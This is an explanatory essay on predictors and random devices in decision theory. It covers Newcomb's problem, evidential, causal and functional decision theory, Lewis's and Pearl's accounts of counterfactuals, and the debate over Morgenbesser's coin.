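# Predictors and random devices in decision problems, and what they show about counterfactuals

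## Predictors, random devices and two ways to read "if I did this"

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the results of each option are uncertain. The usual method is to give every possible result of each option a value and a probability, then pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values. This requires the probability of a result *if* one takes the option, and philosophers disagree about what that "if" means. The disagreement makes no difference in most ordinary decisions, but it matters a great deal in thought experiments about a predictor, someone or something that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the chooser chooses. The predictor is sometimes called Omega. Some of these thought experiments also include a random device, such as a coin, a lottery or a quantum source, whose outcome the chooser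 does not influence and the predictor may or may not foresee.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a predictor whose forecasts of your choices you trust enormously. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all this, but not what the predictor forecast.

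| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events is essential. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells it out as a procedure: the predictor examines the participant, makes a forecast and fills the boxes, and only then does the participant go to a separate room with ample time to think. If the thinking came before the filling, it might influence the forecast, and the puzzle would disappear. (Nozick also ruled that anyone who leaves the choice to a coin finds the opaque box empty.)

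The case for taking one box is that people who do so usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both usually find that box empty. The case for taking both is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the one, as each column of the table shows. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

### The two formulas

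Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. A₁ is the act of taking one box, and A₂ is the act of taking both. S₁ is the state in which the predictor forecast one box, and S₂ is the state in which it forecast both. P(S₁ | A₁) is the probability that the predictor forecast one box, given that you take one box. P(S₁) is your probability for that forecast before you take into account what you will do.

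EDT's values, in dollars, are

V(A₁) = P(S₁ | A₁) × 1,000,000 + P(S₂ | A₁) × 0

V(A₂) = P(S₁ | A₂) × 1,001,000 + P(S₂ | A₂) × 1,000

and CDT's are

U(A₁) = P(S₁) × 1,000,000 + P(S₂) × 0

U(A₂) = P(S₁) × 1,001,000 + P(S₂) × 1,000.

The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the chooser's goals. The two pairs of formulas have the same payoffs and differ only in whether the probability of the forecast is conditional on the act.

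Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then P(S₁ | A₁) = R and P(S₁ | A₂) = 1 − R, so EDT's values are R × 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 for both. At R = 0.9 these are 900,000 and 101,000, so EDT favours one box. Setting the two expressions equal gives 2R × 1,000,000 = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005. EDT therefore favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

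You can apply CDT without a figure for R, because U(A₂) exceeds U(A₁) by exactly 1,000 whatever probability you give to S₁. For example, if you are 90 percent confident that the million is there, U(A₁) is 900,000 and U(A₂) is 901,000. If you are 10 percent confident, they are 100,000 and 101,000.

So the theories conflict even when the predictor is far less accurate than the nearly certain one in Nozick's story. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, who defends taking both boxes against moderately accurate predictors, thinks many people would still take only one.

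Defenders of one-boxing often point out that, with R = 0.9, people who follow EDT win $900,000 on average and people who follow CDT win $101,000. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but deny that they measure rationality. They argue that the predictor rewards people for an irrational act, and that everyone who won the million by one-boxing passed up a further $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can even agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, since the disposition influences the forecast. But CDT evaluates the act at the moment of choice, when it is too late to influence the forecast.

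### Two readings of "if"

Suppose a woman reads the weather forecast every morning and takes an umbrella to work when rain is forecast. A man across the street, who has not seen the forecast, can reasonably think that if she takes her umbrella today, it will probably rain. He would be wrong to think that her taking it would make it rain. On a clear morning with a dry forecast, it is false that if she had taken the umbrella, it would have rained, because the day would have stayed dry anyway.

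His first thought is an *evidential conditional*. He supposes that she in fact takes the umbrella and revises his other beliefs to fit, including his belief about what she read at breakfast. The claim about the clear morning is a *causal counterfactual*. It concerns what would happen if she did the act while everything the act does not influence, including the weather, stayed as it actually is. English grammar often marks the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

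The two readings differ in the same way when someone faces the opaque box. "If I take one box, the million is probably there" is a good evidential conditional whenever the predictor is reliable. Read causally, "If I took one box, the million would be there" is true only if the million is already there, in which case "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" is also true.

An evidential conditional also depends on what the person considering it already knows. The woman with the umbrella has read the forecast, so she learns nothing more about the rain from her own act. Neal makes the same point with a predictor who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about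 its contents, and EDT also favours taking both boxes. The 900,000 and the 101,000 are *your* expected values only if nothing you know about yourself changes your estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the act you choose. Neal treats this as a condition on any genuine Newcomb problem.

### Correlation without influence

Two events are *causally independent* when neither influences the other. They are *probabilistically independent* when learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Events can be causally independent without being probabilistically independent, though people easily confuse the two. In an example of Hans Reichenbach's, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurant. On one night in ten the food is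 tainted. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were probabilistically independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3 percent. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the probability that the leading man is ill from 17 percent to about 43 percent, though neither has infected the other.

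The food is a *common cause*. Once you know whether it was tainted, learning whether one actor is ill gives you no further evidence about the other. In Reichenbach's phrase, the common cause "screens off" one illness from the other.

Random devices can show the same pattern. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, because the coin may be weighted that way. But the first toss does not affect the second.

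The interesting cases for decision theory are those where one of the correlated events is an act. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. In many versions, smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that one has the lesion, but giving it up would not remove the lesion. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses the problem as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. Newcomb's problem has much the same structure if the predictor works by examining people, because something already present in the chooser at the examination leads to both the prediction and the choice.

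Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) objected that the dominance argument for taking both boxes assumes that the contents of the opaque box are probabilistically independent of the act. They were right that the contents depend probabilistically on the act. A causal decision theorist answers that dominance requires only causal independence, which holds because the box is already filled or empty when the choice is made. Deciding which kind of independence the argument needs means deciding whether to use conditional probabilities, written with a bar, or the probabilities written without one.

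### Closest worlds and interventions

Holding fixed "whatever the act does not influence" requires an account of what stays the same and what changes when we suppose an act that may never happen. The philosopher David Lewis gave one using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his account, "If A were so, C would be so" is true, roughly, when C holds in the worlds closest to the actual one among those where A holds. Lewis at first measured closeness by ordinary overall similarity, but Kit Fine found a counterexample. If Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a lucky short circuit stops the launch is much more similar to ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters for closeness. The most important criterion is avoiding large, widespread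 breaches of natural law, followed by matching the actual world exactly for as much of history as possible, and then by avoiding small breaches. In Newcomb's problem, this ranking gives a closest two-boxing world that matches ours until just before the choice, so the forecast and the contents of the box are the same there.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl reached a similar result more mechanically. His method represents a situation as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. To suppose an act, we delete the equation for the act, set that variable to the chosen value and recompute everything downstream. This is called an *intervention*, and it leaves everything upstream of the act unchanged. In Sjölander's notation, EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who do a, while CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention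 set everyone's act to a. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which the chooser's predisposition has one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction. Conditioning on the choice gives information about the predisposition, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the choice, so the prediction doesn't change.

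Robert Stalnaker proposed the simplest version of this idea, which replaces P(S | A) in the expected-utility formula with the probability of the counterfactual "if A were done, S would obtain". Random devices cause trouble for this version. Suppose the act is tossing a coin that nobody has tossed. Perhaps neither "it would land heads" nor "it would land tails" is true, and then the probabilities of the two counterfactuals need not add up to one. Lewis avoided the problem by assigning probabilities to *dependency hypotheses*, full specifications of how the things the chooser cares about depend causally on the available acts. Such a hypothesis can specify that tossing the coin would give heads a chance of one half, without specifying how the coin would land. With either formula, CDT favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

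*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both EDT and CDT. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in a predictor's forecast. The choice and the forecast are then linked logically, like the answers of two calculators working the same sum, so no signal needs to pass between them. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "one box", finds that the forecast changes with it, and takes one box.

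### Predictors that never err and predictors that could not

A "perfect predictor" can be one that never errs or one that *could not* err. So far as you know, Nozick's being has never made an incorrect prediction about your choices, and you conclude from this track record that it is "almost certainly" right this time. But even a record that stayed perfect until the end of time would be compatible with the possibility of error. A predictor that *could not* err has something besides its record that rules out mistakes.

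The formulas above do not distinguish the two cases, because a chooser who is certain of a correct forecast sets R = 1 in both. EDT then gives 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. Some philosophers conclude that the choice is now just between a million and a thousand, and that one-boxing is plainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Howard Sobel in rejecting this, because someone who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

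If the predictor could err but never does, that counterfactual is easy to accept, because it describes a mistake that could have happened and didn't. If the predictor could not err, the $1,001,000 in the lower left of the table is ruled out by whatever guarantees the forecast. One must then suppose either that the guarantee fails or that the forecast was different all along. Where the guarantee rests on natural law, Lewis ranks a world with a small local breach of law as closer to ours than one with a changed past, so CDT's verdict stands. But CDT is then evaluating an act by what would happen in a world where our laws do not quite hold. Whether someone facing such a predictor is free to take both boxes at all is a further question.

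Neal declines to discuss R = 1 because nobody, he argues, could be absolutely certain of having met a perfect predictor. He also notes that even the most skilled predictor must fail if both boxes are transparent and the participant would take both on seeing the million but only one on seeing an empty box. Whether a predictor could err therefore always depends partly on what the chooser gets to see.

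### Chancy devices and devices that are merely hard to forecast

The word "random" is ambiguous in a similar way. Neal imagines a participant who decides to take one box if the sum of the digits in his phone number is even. Until he adds them up, he gives "even" a probability of one half. But chance plays no part, because the sum was fixed when he got the number, and a predictor who had a phone directory and knew his plan could forecast his choice. An ordinary coin toss may also be predictable, though harder to predict. Neal supposes that a predictor powerful enough to simulate a participant's thoughts would also have to simulate the surroundings, perhaps including the coins.

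If quantum mechanics is as indeterministic as many physicists take it to be, nothing in the world beforehand settles where a photon that passes through a narrow slit will strike a screen. Philosophers call the probabilities of the possible results *objective chances* and distinguish them from *credences*, which are a person's degrees of belief. For the parity of the phone number, the credence is one half but the chance is already zero or one. For a suitable quantum device, both are one half, and a predictor who works only from the present state of the world can learn only the odds. A thought experiment can still include a predictor who knows the result in advance by some other means, so we have to stipulate separately that a result is chancy and that it is unforeseeable.

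MacDermott and colleagues propose that a randomised trial could, in principle, measure the quantity that CDT maximises. Experimenters would find people similar to you who face the same problem, assign their acts at random, and record what they get. The assignment must come from outside, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. Suppose the predictor has forecast one box for half the participants, and a random device it cannot foresee assigns the acts. Those assigned one box then collect $500,000 on average, and those assigned both collect $501,000. The $1,000 difference is the advantage CDT attributes to taking both boxes. The result depends heavily on the predictor's lack of foresight. If it can foresee the device nine times in ten and fills the boxes accordingly, the averages return to $900,000 and $101,000, although the acts have no more influence over the boxes' contents than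 before. An evidential decision theorist can accept every figure from the first trial and reply that it concerns acts a device imposed on people, whereas the participant in Newcomb's problem chooses for herself, and the predictor has studied how she chooses.

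## A bet on a coin that the bettor cannot influence

Sidney Morgenbesser, a philosopher at Columbia University, described a case with a random device and no predictor. Loewenstein (2021), in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, gives a careful version. A machine fires a single photon towards two slits whenever someone presses its button. The machine makes a coin land heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. Each outcome has a chance of one half, and nothing beforehand settles which will occur. Just before Susan presses the button, Lucky gets the chance to bet on heads but bets on tails. His bet has no effect on how or when she presses. The coin lands heads, so Lucky loses.

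Most people immediately accept that if Lucky had bet heads, he would have won. This causal counterfactual is about a situation where he bet differently, and it is disputed. The closely related evidential conditional "if he bet heads, he won" is beyond dispute when said by someone who saw the coin land heads but doesn't know how Lucky bet.

The counterfactual also depends on hindsight. Before Susan presses the button, "if I bet heads, I will win" has an even chance of being right. Phillips (2007) observes in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* that we seem to accept a "would have" statement afterwards even though nobody could reasonably have accepted the matching "will" statement beforehand.

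### Why Lewis's ranking leaves a tie

On Lewis's account, it is true that Lucky would have won if he had bet heads only if some world where he bets heads and wins is closer to the actual world than any world where he bets heads and loses. The first three criteria in Lewis's 1979 ranking of closeness concern breaches of natural law and exact match with the actual world. The fourth is rough resemblance in particular matters of fact, which he said had "little or no importance".

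Lucky bets heads in two possible worlds, but the coin lands heads in one and tails in the other. Both worlds require the same small breach of law to change his bet. Both match our world exactly until that breach but not afterwards, because Lucky has said something different and the effects spread. Neither requires another breach, because the laws allow the photon to enter either slit. So the two worlds tie on the first three criteria.

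The fourth criterion doesn't reliably break the tie. The heads world resembles ours in how the coin lands, while the tails world resembles ours in that Lucky loses. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, points out that either fact could have the wider consequences. If we add to the story that a win for Lucky would prompt Nixon to press the nuclear button, the tails world resembles ours far more. If the two worlds tie, then on Lewis's account Lucky might have won, but it is false that he would have.

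Giving rough resemblance more weight would also cause trouble in other cases. *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (Walters 2009) compares the coin with an example of Pavel Tichý's. Fred always takes his hat when it rains, and half the time when it doesn't. It is raining, and Fred has his hat. "If it had not been raining, Fred would have taken his hat" seems false, although a dry world where he takes it resembles ours more than one where he leaves it at home. So we hold fixed how the coin landed, but not whether Fred took his hat. Lewis knew that the examples conflicted, and wrote, "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why."

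Schwarz (2009), in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, thinks that Lewis and his critics were both wrong to test the 1979 ranking on this case. Lewis meant the ranking only for deterministic worlds, where the laws and the state of the world at one time settle everything that follows. Schwarz adds that if we apply it to a thoroughly chancy world, Lucky would have won after all. A chance event could make Lucky bet heads, and further chance events could then make the world match the actual future exactly, all without breaking a law. The worlds where this happens are the closest, and the coin lands heads in all of them.

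But that reasoning has unwelcome results in other cases. Suppose Nixon's button is connected to the missiles by a wire that sometimes fails by chance. Then he could press it, the signal could fail and every trace could disappear without breaking any laws, and a world where that happened would be closer to ours than a world with a nuclear war. Lewis returned to chancy worlds in 1986 and added a penalty for "quasi-miracles", lawful coincidences in which chance events produce a pattern that looks arranged. Schaffer's argument about Lucky uses this later ranking, so Schwarz's complaint about scope doesn't defeat it. The penalty rules out the erasure of every trace of the bet, so the two worlds are again equally close to ours.

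The penalty also creates a new problem. Suppose Fred flips coins compulsively, and Lucky bets that Fred will not get a million tails in a row. Fred gets them, and Lucky loses. It seems that if Lucky had bet on a million tails, he would have won. But a million tails in a row is a quasi-miracle, so Lewis's 1986 ranking favours worlds where Fred gets an unremarkable mixture of heads and tails, which implies that Lucky would have lost that bet too.

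In the discussion below his post, Schwarz argues that a deterministic coin could not raise the original problem. If the bet makes no difference to the toss, the coin lands as it actually did and Lewis's ranking gives the expected answer. If changing the bet would change how the coin lands, it is no longer intuitive that Lucky would have won. Schwarz compares this with asking whether a coin would still have landed heads if someone had tossed it with the other hand. One commenter disagrees, because people express this kind of regret without thinking about how their words might disturb the air around a coin. He suspects that the intuition is widespread but not very stable.

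### Holding fixed what the bet does not influence

Schaffer proposes that a match with the actual world should count towards closeness only if it concerns something causally independent of the antecedent, the part of the conditional after "if". How the coin lands is causally independent of Lucky's bet, but whether he wins is not. The heads world's match with the actual landing therefore counts and the tails world's match with his loss does not, so the heads world is closer and Lucky would have won. The same rule deals with the million tails, because Schaffer can drop the penalty for quasi-miracles.

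Our judgements seem to follow causal independence. If we suppose Lucky had swatted an ordinary coin in mid-air instead of changing his bet, we say only that he might have won. Schaffer also notes that the sound of someone betting slightly disturbs an ordinary coin's path, and that people tend to reverse their judgement once they think about this. The photon machine removes that complication.

Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, prefers to hold fixed whatever is *probabilistically* independent of the antecedent. He supports this with a variation on the example of Fred and his hat, in which Fred takes the hat 90 percent of the time in rain and 50 percent of the time in fine weather. It is raining and he takes the hat, but on this occasion the rain does not influence him. If it had been dry, he might have noticed and left the hat behind, or he might not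 have noticed.

Noordhof reads Schaffer as saying that whether Fred takes his hat depends causally on the rain only if rain would cause him to take it and dry weather would cause him to leave it. Neither holds here, so Schaffer would have to hold fixed that Fred took the hat and conclude that he would still have taken it. That seems wrong. Noordhof's own rule avoids this conclusion because 90 percent differs from 50 percent. Schaffer might avoid it too by defining causal dependence more broadly, but he would then have to explain how his definition applies when an influence is only probabilistic.

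Schaffer objects to Noordhof that winning, like the coin's landing, is probabilistically independent of the bet. Lucky has an even chance of winning whether he bets heads or tails, so Noordhof's rule seems to hold his loss fixed along with the coin. Noordhof replies that Lucky might not have bet at all, in which case his chance of winning would have been zero. He also replies that we should hold the coin's landing fixed first. Lucky is then certain to win if he bets heads and certain to lose if he bets tails, so winning is no longer independent of the bet.

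The first reply fails if Lucky has to bet one way or the other. The second reply depends on starting with the coin, and probabilities alone give us no reason to start there.

### The same probabilities with opposite counterfactuals

An example in Nisan's *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* shows why. Let A be a guess about a fair coin and C the way the coin lands. Let X = A XOR C ("exclusive or"), which is 0 if the guess matches the coin and 1 if it doesn't. In Lucky's case, A is his bet and X records whether he loses. Suppose he is equally likely to bet heads or tails.

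| Bet (A) | Coin (C) | X = A XOR C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0 (Lucky wins) | 1/4 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 (Lucky loses) | 1/4 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 (Lucky loses) | 1/4 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 (Lucky wins) | 1/4 |

The third row shows what actually happened. If we change the bet to heads and hold C fixed, we move to the first row, and Lucky wins. If we change the bet but hold X fixed instead, we move to the second row, where the coin lands tails and Lucky loses again. Nisan calls the second answer "clearly silly", because it makes the coin change along with the bet.

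Yet C and X are both probabilistically independent of A. Whichever way Lucky bets, the coin has probability one half of landing heads, and X has probability one half of being 1. Noordhof's ordering can also be reversed. If we hold X fixed first, the bet determines how the coin lands, so C rather than X is no longer independent of A.

Nisan uses the term *thin counterfactual* for any way of answering "what if?" questions that fits the probabilities. For a fair coin, we can build one by choosing, for each possible bet a, a rule φ(a) that either leaves the coin's two faces alone or swaps them. A comment on *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives the general formula. If the bet was a and the coin landed c, then with bet a′ it would have landed

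φ(a′)(φ(a)⁻¹(c)).

Here φ(a)⁻¹ undoes the rule φ(a). If both rules leave the faces unchanged, the formula always gives the actual landing, so it holds C fixed. If φ(tails) leaves them unchanged and φ(heads) swaps them, the formula holds X fixed. In the second case, undoing φ(tails) for Lucky leaves heads as heads, and applying φ(heads) then turns it into tails.

A biased coin, like a fair one, is compatible with more than one model. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and let Z be a hidden number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one model, the coin lands heads when Z is below 0.6, whatever the bet. In another, it lands heads when Z is below 0.6 if Lucky bets tails, and when Z is above 0.4 if he bets heads. Both models give heads a probability of 0.6 on either bet.

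Lucky bets tails and the coin lands heads, so Z is below 0.6 in both models. In the first model, the coin would certainly have landed heads if he had bet heads. In the second, it would have landed heads only if Z was between 0.4 and 0.6, which has a probability of one third given that Z is below 0.6. Nisan's most general definition allows both answers.

So a joint probability distribution over the bet and the coin does not by itself determine the counterfactual. To choose one thin counterfactual as the right one, we need what Nisan calls a *thick* concept of counterfactuals. Pearl's method of interventions is thick because its equations include the information that the bet does not influence the coin. Nisan is mainly concerned with uncertainty about the results of calculations, where we may have probabilities but no causal model to choose between the thin counterfactuals.

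### Where the causal information comes from

If we need causal information to assess counterfactuals, we can't straightforwardly use counterfactuals to explain causation, as Lewis wanted to. In the simplest version of his idea, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This explanation is circular if we must already know what influences what to judge whether the second event would have happened.

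Edgington concludes that we should stop trying to explain causation by counterfactuals. Schaffer thinks the circle is harmless. Facts about causes and counterfactuals could both depend on how events in the world are arranged, even if neither concept can be defined without the other. He argues that concepts rarely have strict definitions, and that causation and counterfactuals can still help to explain each other. Causal decision theorists can also accept the circle if they take causal influence as given.

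Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to avoid it. In his version of the case, you decline a one-dollar bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. He models it with the equation

W := B × H.

B is 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, H is 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and W is your winnings in dollars. In fact, you didn't bet and the coin landed heads, so B = 0, H = 1 and W = 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, Gallow sets B to 1 and leaves H alone. W is then 1, so you would have won.

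Anyone can write down an equation that gives the answer they want, so Gallow needs a test for whether a model is correct. He requires three things:

- The variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. We could not put A, C and X in one model, for example, because any two of them settle the third.
- The equation must hold in every world not too different from ours where the variables on the right take any of their possible values.
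- No variable on the right may influence another. Gallow tests this by asking whether one is a function of the others across those same nearby worlds.

The nearby worlds where you bet include some where the coin lands heads and some where it lands tails. How the coin lands is therefore not a function of your bet, and the model passes the third test. This same mixture of worlds prevents the counterfactual from being true on Lewis's theory. Gallow instead uses the mixture as evidence that the bet doesn't influence the coin, and then holds the coin fixed, so he doesn't have to assume anything about causal influence at the start.

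Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), objects that this makes it too easy to win. Suppose someone will flip the coin gently with the left hand if you bet, and vigorously with the right hand if you don't. You don't bet, and the coin lands heads. If you had bet, the flip would have been entirely different, and nobody knows how the coin would have landed. But Gallow's simple model still seems to pass his tests, and it implies that you would have won. Gallow replied in the comments that the bet influences which hand flips the coin, the hand influences the coin's speed and spin, and these influence how it lands. He said the simple model is incorrect because it leaves these influences out. He conceded that his theory needs a fuller treatment of influences that don't settle their effects.

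### Doubts about whether Lucky would have won

The repairs all assume that the ordinary judgement about Lucky is right. Michael Slote, who first reported Morgenbesser's case in 1978, suspected that the judgement might be wrong. He suggested telling the losing bettor that the coin might have come up differently if he had bet on heads.

Dorothy Edgington thought this was too much to accept. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) illustrates her point with similar cases. You toss two chancy coins, a nickel and a dime, neither of which influences the other, and you win a prize if both land heads. The nickel lands heads and the dime tails. You naturally wish the dime had landed heads, because then you would have won. But that wish makes sense only if the nickel would still have landed heads. Similarly, a goalkeeper has to dive before seeing where the ball will go, and luckily dives the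 right way. She thinks she would have let in a goal if she had dived the other way.

Edgington's lottery example is even more awkward for Slote's view. In it, your rival wins a chancy lottery at odds of a million to one. Slote's view implies that your rival would almost certainly have lost if you had scratched your nose a minute earlier.

Phillips accepts this conclusion. He thinks it sounds absurd because we are used to ordinary coins and cards, which behave more or less deterministically. In one of Phillips's examples, a poker player named Doyle folds the three and five of clubs. The dealer then turns over the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given Doyle an unbeatable hand. With a shuffled deck, Doyle can rightly say he would have won if he had stayed in, because those cards were already on top.

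Now suppose that a truly random generator produces the cards at a fixed time after the betting starts, whatever Doyle does. Phillips says that Doyle is then entitled to say only "if I had stayed in and those cards had come up, I would have won". Keeping all the causes of a chance event the same keeps its probability the same but doesn't guarantee the same result. With the shuffled deck, the longer claim amounts to the same thing as "if I had stayed in, I would have won", which is why we fail to notice the difference.

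This disagreement doesn't affect decisions made before the toss. Lewis's version of causal decision theory needs only the chances, and everyone agrees that Lucky has an even chance of winning whichever way he bets. The disagreement matters more for reasoning about the past. In an example Edgington takes from Frank Jackson, lava from an ancient volcano was heading for one valley until an unexpected earthquake diverted it into another. A geologist who knows about the earthquake finds the second valley buried and infers that there was an eruption, because an eruption would have buried that valley. Edgington concludes that sound reasoning uses hindsight about chance events. Phillips replies that the geologist needs only the probability that lava would bury the valley given both an eruption and an earthquake.

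Loewenstein agrees that determinism misleads us, and examines Arif Ahmed's argument for the ordinary judgement. Ahmed reasons that if something makes no difference to an actual event, the event would still have happened without it. Lucky's failure to bet heads made no difference to the toss, so the coin would still have landed heads if Lucky had bet heads. Loewenstein denies that the first step holds for chancy events. If we go back to just before the bet, make the smallest change that gets Lucky to bet heads and let events unfold, the photon can still enter either slit.

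She also explains why Ahmed's first step seems obvious. If a basketball shot has a 99.9 percent chance of going in when it leaves the player's hand, and it goes in, it would almost certainly still have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different. Most everyday events have chances this close to 1 once we take all their causes into account, so we rarely notice an exception.

Her main argument against holding fixed whatever is causally independent concerns another conditional: "If Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan, the coin would have landed heads." This seems false, since it would have been a different toss with an even chance of tails. But who presses the button, and when and how, makes no difference to the odds. Pressing it causes the coin to land one way or the other, but doesn't cause it to land heads *rather than* tails. In that sense the result is causally independent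 of who presses, so Schaffer's rule would hold it fixed and make the conditional true.

Loewenstein says the same argument works against probabilistic independence. It also seems to be a problem for Gallow. He could answer the example of the two hands by pointing to the coin's speed and spin, but this case has nothing comparable that the choice of presser could influence.

Jonathan Bennett distinguishes the two conditionals by holding a result fixed only if it comes about through the same causal chain as it actually did. If Lucky had bet heads, Susan's press would still have led to the coin's landing, but if Lucky had pressed the button himself, a new chain would have begun. Loewenstein considers this ad hoc, because the chain makes no difference to whether the photon goes left or right.

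Walters offers a separate argument for Bennett's rule. Susan would have pressed the button whichever way Lucky bet. So if the coin would have landed heads had Lucky bet heads, it would also have landed heads had Lucky bet heads *and* Susan pressed the button. But Susan's press is now part of the antecedent and is causally relevant to the coin's landing, so a rule that holds fixed only what is independent of the antecedent can no longer hold the landing fixed. Bennett's rule can, because the causal chain from press to landing is unchanged. The argument gives people who already accept the judgement about Lucky a reason to prefer causal chains to independence, but it gives no reason to accept that judgement. Loewenstein presents her own case as grounds for doubting the judgement rather than as proof that it is false.

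Goodsell's argument doesn't depend on any diagnosis of our intuitions. Suppose people toss infinitely many chancy coins, none of which influences any other, and by coincidence they all land heads. Pick one coin and call it c. Say that a set of coins lands in a "normal pattern" if infinitely many of them land heads and infinitely many don't. Since c is isolated from the others, the reasoning we applied to Lucky supports this:

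1. If the coins *other than c* had landed in a normal pattern, c would still have landed heads.

We have no such confidence in a second claim:

2. If *all* the coins, including c, had landed in a normal pattern, c would still have landed heads.

Here c is just one of the coins we suppose landed differently, so the second claim seems to have about an even chance of being true. But adding one coin to an infinite set can't change whether the set lands in a normal pattern, so the two antecedents are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories both include a principle called Substitution, under which such antecedents have the same counterfactual consequences. So either both claims are true or neither is.

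The two claims appear to conflict. If the second claim holds for c, it should hold for every other coin, since nothing makes c special. Then each coin would have landed heads if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern, so none would have landed tails, even though a normal pattern contains infinitely many tails. Restricting the claim to some coins doesn't help, because we could have picked any coin as c and argued the same way. Goodsell concludes that we can't accept the first claim.

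He then connects the first claim to more familiar cases. Imagine that the other coins are inside a computer near Alpha Centauri, which prints YES if they land in a normal pattern and NO otherwise. It prints NO, and you toss a coin on Earth that lands heads. It seems obvious that your coin would still have landed heads if the computer had printed YES, but this is the first claim, with your coin as c. Goodsell therefore thinks we should withhold judgement too about whether Lucky's coin would have landed heads if he had bet on it.

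The argument should persuade only people who accept Substitution. Goodsell accepts the principle without arguing for it, and he acknowledges that Kit Fine used a similar puzzle to argue against it. Someone who is more confident about the nickel and the dime than about Substitution can follow Fine and reject the principle, but both Lewis and Stalnaker built their theories on it.

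## Newcomb's problem when the chooser may toss a coin

Lucky's coin settled whether he won his bet, but the chooser in Newcomb's problem could let a coin settle which act to perform. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asks the computer scientist Scott Aaronson why you couldn't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. If nobody can predict the coin, it seems nobody can predict the act either.

Suppose the chooser picks a probability p of taking one box, and a random device then determines whether she takes one box or both. A fair coin gives p = 0.5. She is certain to take one box if p = 1 and both if p = 0.

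### How often the forecast can be right

Let f be the probability that the predictor forecasts one box. The forecast may depend on p and on anything else about the chooser, but if the predictor cannot foresee the device, it can't depend on how the device turns out. For a given p, the forecast and the act are therefore probabilistically independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. The forecast is right if it is "one box" and she takes one, or if it is "both boxes" and she takes both:

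P(right) = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)f.

As f goes from 0 to 1, the predictor's chance of being right moves in a straight line from 1 − p to p, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, max(p, 1 − p). If p is 0.8, the predictor does best by forecasting one box every time, which makes it right 80 percent of the time. If p is 0.5, it is right half the time whatever it forecasts.

If an unforeseeable device gives both acts some chance, no forecast of the choice can be certain to be right, even if the predictor knows the exact chances. So the same story can't include both such a device and a predictor who could not err.

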